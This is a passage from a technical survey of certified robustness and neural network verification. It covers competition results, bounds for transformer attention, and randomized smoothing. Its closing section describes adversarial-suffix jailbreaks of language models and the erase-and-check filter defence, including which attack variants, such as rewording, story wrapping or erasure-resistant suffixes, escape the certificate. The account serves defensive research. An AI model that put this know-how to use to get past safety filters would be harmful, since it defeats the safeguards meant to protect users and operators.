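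VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger of the two vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every VGG-16 query and left 75 transformer queries open. Attention, the operation that distinguishes transformers, is harder to bound than ReLU. Size is a poor predictor of difficulty even among ReLU networks. The largest lattice networks have 67 million parameters, but many are zero because the developers rewrote a sparse design as an ordinary layered network. These networks also have only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input region into small squares.

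In the CROWN formula, the term multiplied by ε has one part for each input that can change. With coefficients of typical size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, five inputs add 0.005 to the bound and 3,072 inputs add about 3. Part of this increase is real because an attacker who can change more pixels can move the output further. But more free inputs also widen the range at every neuron, which makes the approximation worse.

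Some benchmark designers reduce the number of inputs by putting an image generator in front of the network. In one benchmark, where the network steers an aircraft, the inputs are four numbers instead of thousands of pixels. MetaRoom's perturbation is a single number, the movement of a camera along or around one axis, but its specification gives each of the 5,376 pixel values its own range and so includes images that no camera position could produce.

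Yet MetaRoom was nearly solved, because the movements are minute, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. The size of the perturbation can matter more than the number of inputs. At an undecided neuron, the upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is

```
−l·u/(u − l)
```

For a range from −w to w, this error is w/2. Doubling the perturbation roughly doubles the ranges in the first layer, so it doubles the error at neurons that were already undecided and makes other neurons undecided. The errors compound in later layers. The VGG-16 result is therefore hard to interpret. Its queries change anywhere from one pixel value to all of them, but the benchmark description does not give the size of the changes.

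If a perturbation leaves every neuron on one side of zero, the network is linear over the whole input region and CROWN's bound is exact, whatever the number of parameters. Undecided neurons are the source of all the looseness in a ReLU network. The ReluSplitter benchmark demonstrates this by rewriting networks so that they compute the same function with more undecided neurons. One way to do so uses the identity

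```
z  =  2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)
```

If z always lies between 1 and 3, a single ReLU applied to z is always on and causes no error. The right-hand side has the same value but contains two undecided ReLUs. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of 220 queries and nnenum solved 24. The original networks included those from the ACAS Xu benchmark, on which both tools had settled every query.

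Networks with a bad theoretical worst case can also be manageable in practice. Another benchmark encodes 3-SAT formulas as networks, using pieces like those in the proof that verification is NP-complete. The formulas have up to 100 variables, and α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA each settled all 100 formulas. Good pruning is evidently very effective on random formulas of this size.

### Two GPUs and the slopes that fill them

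For large networks, the bounds may not fit in a GPU's memory, because CROWN has to store the coefficients of its linear bounds as well as the network's weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of splitting this storage between two GPUs, both borrowed from the training of large models.

Tensor parallelism divides both the matrices and the computation between GPUs. For the network whose bounds had needed nearly 27 gigabytes on one GPU, it cut peak memory to 13.5 gigabytes on each of two. In deeper networks, however, CROWN needs a range for every neuron in the middle layers, and computing those ranges properly would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for those layers instead, which caused the drift of up to 792 mentioned earlier. With only one pair of divided layers, there was no ReLU between pairs to approximate again, and the results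 differed from ordinary CROWN only by rounding error.

The alternative, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage. Each GPU keeps half of every weight matrix, and the GPUs assemble one full matrix at a time just before using it. The arithmetic does not change, and the bounds matched those from a single GPU bit for bit. Peak memory fell by 34 to 39% on networks with at least 4,096 neurons per layer, but the saving was negligible for layers of 1,024 neurons or fewer.

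These savings apply when a verifier computes bounds once, but they disappeared during branch and bound. In the example above, the best slope was 1/2 before the split and 1 in the case x ≥ 0, so a verifier has to store separate slopes for every neuron in every case it works on. The weights of one network in the experiments, a classifier of handwritten digits, take up 1.5 megabytes. With batches of 4,096 cases, its slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes. Dividing the weights between two GPUs increased peak memory use on each one from 1,537 to 1,541 megabytes.

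A larger image classifier showed the same pattern, with 95 megabytes of weights and more than 4 gigabytes of slopes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes among GPUs. They tested only two GPUs, and with more, the undivided coefficients of the bounds would take up a growing share of the memory used by the sharded scheme. More memory would let a verifier process more cases at a time, but it would not reduce the number of cases that a proof needs.

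### Training a network to be verifiable

Developers can also change the network instead of the verifier. In certified training, the training procedure computes bounds on the network's outputs over a small box of inputs around each example, and penalises the network when these bounds would allow a wrong label. Gradient descent then favours weights that keep the bounds tight. The bounds are often intervals, because these are quick enough to recompute at every step.

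The drawback is lower accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks they describe as state of the art. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and ordinary classifiers label well over 90% of them correctly. TinyImageNet has 200 kinds. An allowed change of 2/255 means that each colour value can rise or fall by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. An image counts as certified if the network labels it correctly and α,β-CROWN proves that no allowed change alters the label.

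| Images and allowed change | Network | Correct | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

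A CIFAR-10 classifier protected against pixel changes of 8/255, which are hard for a person to see, misclassifies more than two in five unaltered photographs. Few users would accept that loss of accuracy in an ordinary application. At 2/255 the loss is smaller, but robustness is proved for only two-thirds of the images.

The timeouts also make it difficult to tell which network is more robust. At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the normal one. But if every query that timed out had been provable, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the normal one 72.6%, so the wide network may be more robust. Each query had a limit of 1,000 seconds, so the 2,994 timeouts across the six networks used about 35 days of computing without producing an answer.

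Certified training also requires the developer to choose the property before training, and the property must be expressible as a box of inputs. It therefore does little for someone who wants to verify an existing large model.

### Rounding errors and false proofs

Because computers round after each operation, the order of additions can change the result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 if the computer works from left to right, because rounding discards the 1. If it subtracts first, the answer is 1. Different processors add the terms of a layer in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

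In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the competition twice. Under the strict rule, which determined the official ranking, a counterexample had to break the property when the organisers ran it. Under the alternative rule, it could fall short of breaking the property by up to one millionth. This allowance raised the number of incorrect answers in the regular track from 62 to 495.

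Most of the increase came from SobolBox, which bases its positive answers on sampling. NNV also used a statistical method on some benchmarks, and on CIFAR-100 it reported 190 of the 200 properties as proved. It ranked first there under the strict rule, ahead of α,β-CROWN, which proved 100. Under the alternative rule, NNV came last with −1,140 points because rivals' counterexamples refuted 19 of its answers.

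Real proof methods also produced false proofs. SoundnessBench consists of 50 queries, each about a false property. Its designers planted a counterexample in each network where the usual search methods tend to miss it. NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA reported 18. These 30 false proofs earned points under the strict rule, but under the alternative rule NeuralSAT lost 1,800 points in penalties and CORA lost 2,700. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues say that future competitions may use the known answers as the reference in such cases.

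But a tolerance can also lead to a correct proof being penalised, because it slightly changes what counts as a counterexample. PyRAT lost 300 points for two proofs on MetaRoom that the strict rule had accepted, and those proofs may well have been correct. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues adopted a compromise under which the input of a counterexample must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the team that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise a rival's proof.

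A verifier can guard against rounding errors in its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool is sound under rounding, but in the 2026 report they limit this claim to calculations on CPUs. PyRAT also uses GPUs to handle larger networks.

Bugs in the verifiers are a separate risk, and Vibecheck's developers describe their verifier as "vibe-coded". Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but the competition does not yet require comparable evidence when a tool reports a property as proved. Kaulen and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for each tool to produce a proof that others can check.

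## Transformers: why attention is harder to bound

The two vision transformers in the 2025 competition have at most 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left 75 of the 200 queries about them unresolved. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Both models classify 32-by-32-pixel photographs from CIFAR-10. One has two layers and divides each photograph into four patches of 16 by 16 pixels, while the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. They label 60% and 62% of unaltered photographs correctly.

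In each query, every colour value may change by up to 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. A tool has 100 seconds to prove that the label never changes. Kaulen and colleagues report 125 proofs for α,β-CROWN, 83 for PyRAT and 67 for NeuralSAT. No tool found a counterexample. The benchmark's designers had already removed nearly all the images whose label a strong attack could change, so most of the queries that α,β-CROWN failed to prove are probably true.

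The designers had also made the models easier to verify by keeping the networks shallow and narrow and replacing layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, with a simpler operation.

### What attention computes

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector. An attention head multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query q at one position then determines how much that position reads from each of the n positions:

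```
score:    s_j = (q · k_j) / √d
weight:   a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))
output:   a_1·v_1 + … + a_n·v_n
```

The dot product q · k_j multiplies each of the query's d entries by the matching entry of the key and adds the results. The second line is softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values. A layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their outputs to the token's vector. A small ordinary network then processes each vector separately.

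Attention is harder to bound than a plain ReLU layer because it multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, not just by fixed weights. An attention head first multiplies queries by keys, then attention weights by values. It also mixes positions, so if one word in a sentence can change, every position that attends to it becomes uncertain after a single layer.

### Products of two uncertain numbers

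Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, developed the first robustness verifier for transformers and applied it to sentiment analysis, where a model decides whether a review is positive or negative. Their bounds were much tighter than interval arithmetic. They trap each product between two planes, much as CROWN traps a ReLU between two lines. If q and k are single numbers that each lie between −1 and 1, the upper plane is

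```
q·k  ≤  q − k + 1
```

This bound is exact wherever q = −1 or k = 1, but at q = 1, k = −1 it gives 3 when the product is −1. In general, the largest error equals the width of q's range times the width of k's range. Each attention score in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, adds up 64 such products.

The mirror-image plane, k − q + 1, is exact at that corner and wrong by 4 at the opposite one. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two. The smaller of two upper bounds U1 and U2 is also an upper bound, and a ReLU can express it:

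```
min(U1, U2)  =  U1 − ReLU(U1 − U2)  ≤  (1 − α)·U1 + α·U2
```

The last step replaces the ReLU with CROWN's lower line, which has slope α. The result is again a plane, so a verifier can pass it to the next layer. Setting α = 0 gives Shi and colleagues' plane. In the example, α = 1/2 gives the constant 1, which cuts the largest error from 4 to 2. Liu and colleagues adjust all the slopes with gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs.

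Branch and bound also works less well on products than on ReLUs, because a product stays curved on every piece, while a ReLU split at zero is linear on each piece. Halving the range of q halves the largest error of Shi and colleagues' plane, so no finite number of splits removes the error.

### Weights that sum to one

Suppose a head reads two positions with values 10 and 12, and both scores lie between 0 and 1. Each weight can then be anywhere from 1/(1 + e) = 0.269 to 0.731. A verifier that treats the two weights as separate intervals gets

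```
lowest:   0.269·10 + 0.269·12  =   5.92
highest:  0.731·10 + 0.731·12  =  16.08
```

But a weighted average of 10 and 12 cannot be 6 or 16. The lower bound uses weights that sum to 0.54, and the upper bound uses weights that sum to 1.46. The weights must sum to 1, so a_1 = 1 − a_2 and the output is 10 + 2·a_2, which ranges from 10.54 to 11.46. Ignoring this constraint makes the range eleven times too wide.

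DeepT, a verifier that Bonaert and colleagues published in 2021, tracks such links. It writes uncertain numbers as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each between −1 and 1. Here the weights would be 0.5 + 0.231·e and 0.5 − 0.231·e, where e is now a noise term. The output is then 11 − 0.462·e, which has the correct range. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) lists among DeepT's improvements the sum-to-one constraint and a way to reduce the number of noise terms, which otherwise grows during the calculation.

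*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves this step exactly for any number of positions, given a range for each score and a fixed value at each position. Changing one score alone moves the output steadily in one direction, so the output reaches its extremes when each score is at one end of its range. With n positions, that leaves 2^n combinations, but the output is largest when the positions with the largest values have their highest scores and the others have their lowest. A verifier can therefore sort the positions by value and try only the n + 1 possible cut-offs between the two groups. For 128 positions, that means 129 combinations instead of about 10^38.

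They also prove that no sound method using only the score ranges and the values can give a tighter bound. Any improvement has to use information about how the scores depend on each other or on the values.

### Scores and values move together

A position's key and value are both computed from the same vector, so a change that raises its score may also lower its value. Suppose there are two positions. The first has score t and value 12 − 2t, with t between −0.5 and 0.5, and the second has score 0 and value 10. Bounding the first position's score and value separately gives an output of at most 11.87, which combines the highest score (at t = 0.5) with the highest value (at t = −0.5). No single t gives both, and the true maximum is 11.13.

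*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) avoids many such impossible combinations by solving one larger optimisation problem for the whole head. The problem has extra variables for the products of weights and token changes, and convex constraints that tie these products to the changes. Ataei proves that the error of the resulting bound shrinks with the square of the perturbation. The error of interval bounds and the true movement of the head's output both shrink in proportion to the perturbation. As the perturbation gets smaller, interval bounds therefore stay loose by roughly the same percentage, while the conic bound becomes nearly exact.

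The conic bound is slow to compute. On GPT-2, which accepts up to 1,024 tokens, one solve took a median of 22 seconds when the attention head had five input tokens and 382 seconds when it had 13.

### Layer normalisation

Most transformers also rescale each token's vector in every layer:

```
LN(x)  =  g·(x − mean) / √(variance + small constant) + b
```

The mean and variance come from the entries of that same vector, so the numerator and denominator are both uncertain and depend on each other. For example, a vector with entries x and −x, where x lies between 0.5 and 1.5, has mean 0 and standard deviation x. If g = 1, b = 0 and the small constant is negligible, the first entry of the result is always 1. A verifier that bounds the numerator and denominator separately gets a range from 0.5/1.5 to 1.5/0.5, or 0.33 to 3. If the lower bound on the variance is zero, only the small constant keeps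 the upper bound on the result finite.

Researchers often avoid this division. The competition's vision transformers instead use batch normalisation, which is linear after training because its mean and variance are fixed. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers whose normalisation leaves out the variance, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested networks without layer normalisation. Ataei changes the vectors in GPT-2 after the normalisation, so those bounds do not cover the division either. A proof about an unmodified language model would have to bound it in every layer.

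### What the new verifiers achieved

The three 2026 methods improve different steps, and their results are hard to compare. The weight counts below are estimated from layer sizes and exclude word embeddings.

| Method | Model | Weights | What may change | Gain over earlier bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | One transformer block, images of clothing | 8,000 | Every pixel, by up to 0.02 | Certified images rise from 5.6% to 14.0% |
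| Liu and colleagues | Six-layer sentiment classifier | 9 million | The vector of one word | Certified distance up to 3.6 times as large |
| Liu and colleagues | TinyBERT, four layers | 4.6 million | The vector of one word | Certified distance up to about 2.7 times as large |
| Ataei | GPT-2 small, one head at a time | 200,000 per head | The vectors the head reads | Bounds typically 4 to 20 times tighter |

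Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's biggest gain over plain CROWN was on a simpler network that only tells handwritten 0s from 1s. With pixel changes of up to 0.03, the share of correctly classified digits that they could certify rose from 20% to 78%. With all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. Their method takes well under a tenth of a second per query on small attention blocks. A branch-and-bound verifier with a ten-minute limit took around five minutes on average and certified fewer inputs in the two settings they highlight.

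Longer inputs were harder to certify even with exact softmax bounds. In tests on synthetic attention problems, the method certified 18% of the cases with four tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. Loose bounds explain only part of this decline. The average margin left after the best attack fell from 0.25 with four tokens to 0.01 with 128, so many of the longer cases may not have been robust. But the gap between the certified bound and the attack also widened, from 0.46 to 0.54.

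Liu and colleagues compared their method with a baseline, Shi and colleagues' verifier, by measuring the certified distance, which is the farthest one word's vector can move while the proof still succeeds. The improvement was negligible to slight on one-layer models and grew with depth, as one would expect if errors compound. The table shows the best cases. On one dataset, finding the certified distance for TinyBERT took 281 seconds on average, compared with 4 for the baseline. A faster version that chooses each slope by a simple rule took at most about 70% more time than the baseline and improved the distance by up to 1.8 times on the six-layer models.

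TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, appears to be the largest pretrained transformer for which this line of work reports a non-vacuous end-to-end result, or one about the model's final answer. GPT-2 small is much larger, with about 124 million parameters, but Ataei's bounds cover each of its 144 heads separately. To bound the model's output, a verifier would have to combine the heads in every layer and carry their errors through the rest of the network.

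### Hard in theory

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi attribute the difficulty of verifying transformers to softmax, whereas Ataei attributes it to the query–key product. The two claims can be reconciled. Earlier verifiers did lose precision on softmax, but an efficient exact method exists once the score ranges are known. The product is hard in a stronger sense, as Ataei proves that finding the worst case for a single head is NP-hard even with only two tokens, if both can vary within boxes and one supplies the query.

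Even approximating the worst case is hard in general. Once the score between the two tokens can vary over a range of about 1.1 to 2, no fast algorithm can bound the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range on every such head, unless all NP-complete problems have fast algorithms. The problem becomes easy when the query is fixed, and Ataei computed exact worst cases for GPT-2 heads in this setting in a median of 0.13 seconds.

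*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whole encoders, transformers that read a complete input at once, as a text classifier does. The paper asks whether any input makes the encoder give a certain output, which is the same as asking whether a counterexample exists. For the idealised encoders that theorists usually study, this question is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

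This result depends on assumptions that no deployed model satisfies. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, an encoder has finitely many inputs, so the problem is decidable. Sälzer and colleagues show that it is also decidable if the encoder calculates with a fixed number of bits. Solving it may still be impractical, because they find that some cases with fixed-width arithmetic are NEXPTIME-hard. It has been proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXPTIME-hard problem, while for NP-complete problems this is only thought likely.

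### Vectors that match no word

A language model has one vector, called an embedding, for each token in its fixed vocabulary, and text can enter the model only as these vectors. Few changes to a word's vector therefore produce another word. Suppose a verifier certifies every vector within 0.1 of a word's embedding, and the nearest other word is at a distance of 1. The theorem covers infinitely many vectors, but the original sentence is the only text it covers.

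Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region they certify may contain few meaningful words. Their 2.7-fold increase in certified distance on TinyBERT is therefore hard to interpret, since it matters to a user only if the larger region includes a word someone might type.

A verifier can instead use a box that encloses the vectors of all allowed substitutions, such as synonyms. The safeNLP benchmark does this for rewordings of whole sentences, and Liu and colleagues suggest combining their verifier with the same approach. But the box also contains all the vectors in between, so if the substitutes' vectors are far apart, it may be too large to give a useful bound.

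For a single head, a verifier can avoid the box altogether. Ataei's method fixes one candidate for the query word and asks whether the output can exceed some number λ. Multiplying out the weighted average turns this into the question of whether

```
exp(s_1)·(v_1 − λ) + … + exp(s_n)·(v_n − λ)  >  0
```

Each term now depends on only one word, so the verifier can pick the best substitution at each position separately. It then adjusts λ until it finds the exact maximum, and repeats this for each other query candidate. A 20-word sentence with five options per word has about 95 trillion versions, but this method needs only about 500 scores. Ataei's hardness result does not apply to finite lists because it relies on boxes.

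This shortcut works only in the first layer. After that layer, the vector at each position can depend on the substitutions at every position it attends to, so the positions no longer vary independently. A complete list of the possible vectors could be as long as the list of sentences. For later layers, a verifier has to enclose those vectors in a continuous region, which again includes vectors that no text produces.

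## Randomized smoothing: statistical certificates for large models

The verifiers described so far must analyze a network's computations layer by layer, and for transformers this has worked only up to models about the size of TinyBERT. Randomized smoothing needs only the model's outputs, and researchers have used it to certify image classifiers with more than 850 million parameters. However, the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, and it applies to a modified classifier, not to the original network.

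### A vote among noisy copies

To classify an image, the method adds random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every value in it and asks the network for a label. It repeats this with fresh noise many times and returns the most common label. This voting procedure is the smoothed classifier. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that no change to the image shorter than R can alter the winner, where

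```
R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))
```

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The length of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is about 1.16.

The guarantee is based on the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those consistent with the observed votes. Suppose 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph get the label "cat", and an attacker wants to shift the photograph so that fewer than half do. Cohen and colleagues show that the most vulnerable classifier divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift. Since 99% of the noisy copies fall on the cat side, the boundary must be 2.33σ from the photograph, or 1.16 when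 σ = 0.5. "Cat" keeps its majority until the shift moves the centre of the noise across the boundary, so any shorter shift fails against this classifier and therefore against every other classifier with the same 99% vote.

This argument uses only the vote shares, so it works for any model that someone can run, whatever its layers, attention or number of parameters. No larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone, because the real classifier might be the one with the flat boundary.

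Randomized smoothing is consistent with the result that a verifier without access to a model's internals needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs. That result concerns guarantees about the original model. Smoothing replaces the model with a vote whose shares can only change gradually as the input moves, and it accepts a small chance of error.

### The number of samples caps the radius

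Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence. It then assigns all the remaining probability to the runner-up. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is about 0.989 and the radius is just under 1.15. If the limit is 0.5 or less, the procedure abstains.

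The confidence applies to each image separately. Someone who certifies 50,000 images this way should expect up to 50 false certificates.

Even a unanimous vote does not show that pA is 1. If all n copies agree, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/n), and the radius can be no larger than σ·Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)):

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower limit on pA | Largest radius | With σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
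| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

The last tenfold increase in computation adds only 14% to the radius. Adding more noise raises the cap on the radius faster, but it also obscures the image, so the network makes more mistakes. Raising σ therefore certifies larger radii, but for fewer images.

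### Spread over 150,528 values

ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, each image has 150,528 values, here scaled from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes every value equally, a change of total length 1.16 alters each one by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003. One brightness step is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so the certificate does not cover even a one-step change to every value.

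But the radius covers larger changes to fewer values. A radius of 1.0, for instance, covers a change of 255 steps to one value, 25 steps to each of 100 values, or 8 steps to each of 1,000 values. The certificate is much stronger against a few concentrated edits than against a faint pattern over the whole image.

Many of the queries in the verification competition allow every value to change by up to a fixed amount (an ℓ∞ perturbation). Covering changes of 1/255 in an ImageNet image would take a radius of 1.52, and 8/255 would take 12.2. With 100,000 copies, a radius of 12.2 requires σ to be at least 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white.

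A different kind of noise would not help much. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that any noise distribution guaranteeing ℓ∞ robustness for every base classifier must have a standard deviation that grows at least in proportion to √d on nearly all of the d input values. As d grows, this noise eventually overwhelms the image. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) similarly concludes that Gaussian noise is close to the best choice for large d.

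Cohen and colleagues make a reasonable case that high resolution is less of a problem than it appears, because larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels turns a 224-pixel image into a 56-pixel one and divides the noise by four. The larger image can therefore tolerate four times as much noise, which makes the certified radius four times as large and leaves the guarantee per pixel unchanged. This argument relies on neighbouring pixels being nearly the same, so it does not help with inputs whose values each carry separate information.

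The survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) found plenty of theory about this limit but little work on overcoming it. In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), Xia, Yu and colleagues split each image into two smaller ones and smooth them separately. This raises the upper bound on the radius, but with two equal halves the bound still shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

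### From 49% to 74% on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy images because an ordinary one does badly on them. Denoised smoothing instead puts a network that removes noise in front of an ordinary classifier. The two networks together form a single function, so the theorem still applies without a new proof.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, noticed that diffusion models, a type of image generator, are already trained to remove Gaussian noise. They combined a public diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a public classifier with 305 million, without retraining either. A diffusion model normally removes noise in hundreds of small steps, but they used only one. This took less computation, and the classifier was also more accurate on the denoised images, probably because the extra steps add new noise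 and destroy information about the original image.

The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images classified correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 38.1% | 56% |
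| 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% | 29% |
| Images tested | 500 | 1,000 | 100 |

The last column comes from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025). A denoiser never recovers the original image exactly, so the classifier receives slightly altered images. The paper's method searches for the noise whose removal leaves the images that the classifier handles worst, and trains the classifier on those images. With only 100 test images, the 74% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the lead over Carlini and colleagues at radius 0.5 may be chance. The lead at radius 3.0 is probably real.

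Larger and more accurate models improved the certificates from randomized smoothing, because when a model classifies more noisy images correctly, the correct class wins the vote by a wider margin. Bound propagation, in contrast, usually gives looser bounds for larger networks.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use a second smoothed model to set the noise level σ for each image. Their certificate holds only where σ stays the same, so they certify both models and use the smaller radius. This adds about 60% to the computation needed for inference. On ImageNet, they report relative improvements of 8.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.1% at radius 1.0 over earlier work.

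### The cost of voting

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on one GPU. At that rate, the standard set of 50,000 test images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours (*RRISE*, 2026). Some diffusion methods are much slower. Lei, Berner and colleagues measured 52 minutes for a single image with DensePure, which runs many denoising steps, even with only 10,000 noisy copies of it (*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, 2025).

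Lei and colleagues trained a single network to label noisy images directly. They report that, on average, this reduces computation at inference by a factor of 85 and raises certified accuracy by 5.3% compared with diffusion-based methods. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a speed-up of nearly ten times over standard smoothing. The method approximates the model as linear around each input and uses that approximation to calculate the effect of the noise.

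Certification can happen in advance, but the deployed system must also take a vote over noisy copies of the input for every prediction. In tests by Cohen and colleagues, voting over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per prediction and gave 65% accuracy, but the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. Using 10,000 copies cut abstentions to 1%. An attacker can also cause abstentions by altering an image until the vote is nearly tied, so a certified label does not guarantee that users will always get an answer.

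### Erase-and-check

Gaussian noise does not work on text, because adding it to a token does not produce another token. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a certificate for language models that needs no noise. The paper addresses an automated attack published earlier that year, which appends about 20 tokens of apparent gibberish to a harmful request. The attack succeeded up to 84% of the time, even against models whose weights the attacker could not see.

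The defence relies on a filter, a separate model that labels prompts as harmful or safe. To protect against up to d added tokens at the end of a prompt, erase-and-check does the following:

1. Run the filter on the prompt as received.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, repeating this until d tokens are gone.
3. Block the prompt if the filter flagged any version.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful request, and an attacker appends 15 tokens to it. After 15 erasures, the filter runs on exactly the original request and flags it, whatever the suffix contained. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^100 possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and 21 runs of the filter cover all of them.

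The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on ordinary harmful prompts, which anyone can measure without running an attack. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. Llama 2, a general language model from Meta, detected 92%. DistilBERT, a much smaller model they trained for the task, detected all 120 requests held back for testing. Even if attackers' requests resemble AdvBench, a perfect score on 120 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2.5%.

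The method gives better guarantees than smoothing because it needs only one flag, whereas smoothing needs a majority. This works because attackers want to make harmful prompts look safe and have little reason to do the opposite. The drawback is false alarms. Erasing the last two words of "How do I kill a Python process" leaves "How do I kill a", which a filter might well flag. With up to 20 erasures from the end, the two versions of the method passed 97% and 98% of harmless prompts, but Llama 2 did worse when it had to check more shortened prompts.

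### When the added text can be anywhere

If the attacker can put the extra tokens in the middle of the request, the defence has to try erasing every possible block. If the tokens can be scattered, it has to try every possible subset. For a prompt that is 100 tokens long as received, with up to 20 of them added by the attacker, the numbers are:

| Where the added tokens may be | Growth with length n | Runs of the filter |
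|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | n·d | 1,811 |
| Scattered | n^d | about 7 × 10^20 |

With k separate blocks, the number of runs grows as (n·d)^k. For scattered tokens, Kumar and colleagues measured the DistilBERT version at 0.32 seconds per prompt with up to two erasures, 4.59 seconds with four and 28 seconds with six. They knew of no attack that scattered its tokens this way, but a certificate is supposed to cover unknown attacks too.

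Versions that need less computation give up the guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and caught over 90% of the attacks in a test with suffixes of up to 20 tokens. The sample has only a 30% chance of including the original request, so the filter must often have flagged requests with part of the suffix still attached. This defence is useful, but an attacker who knows about it could look for suffixes that work even when partly erased.

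Even in its strongest form, the certificate covers only additions, so it does not apply if the attacker rewords the request, translates it or replaces a single letter. Many jailbreaks wrap the request in a story longer than any practical erasure limit. The certificate also gives no protection to requests that the filter misses in their plain form. The certified detection rate does not account for false alarms, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100%. The theorem applies only to the filter's label, not to the language model's response.

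### Smoothing for language models

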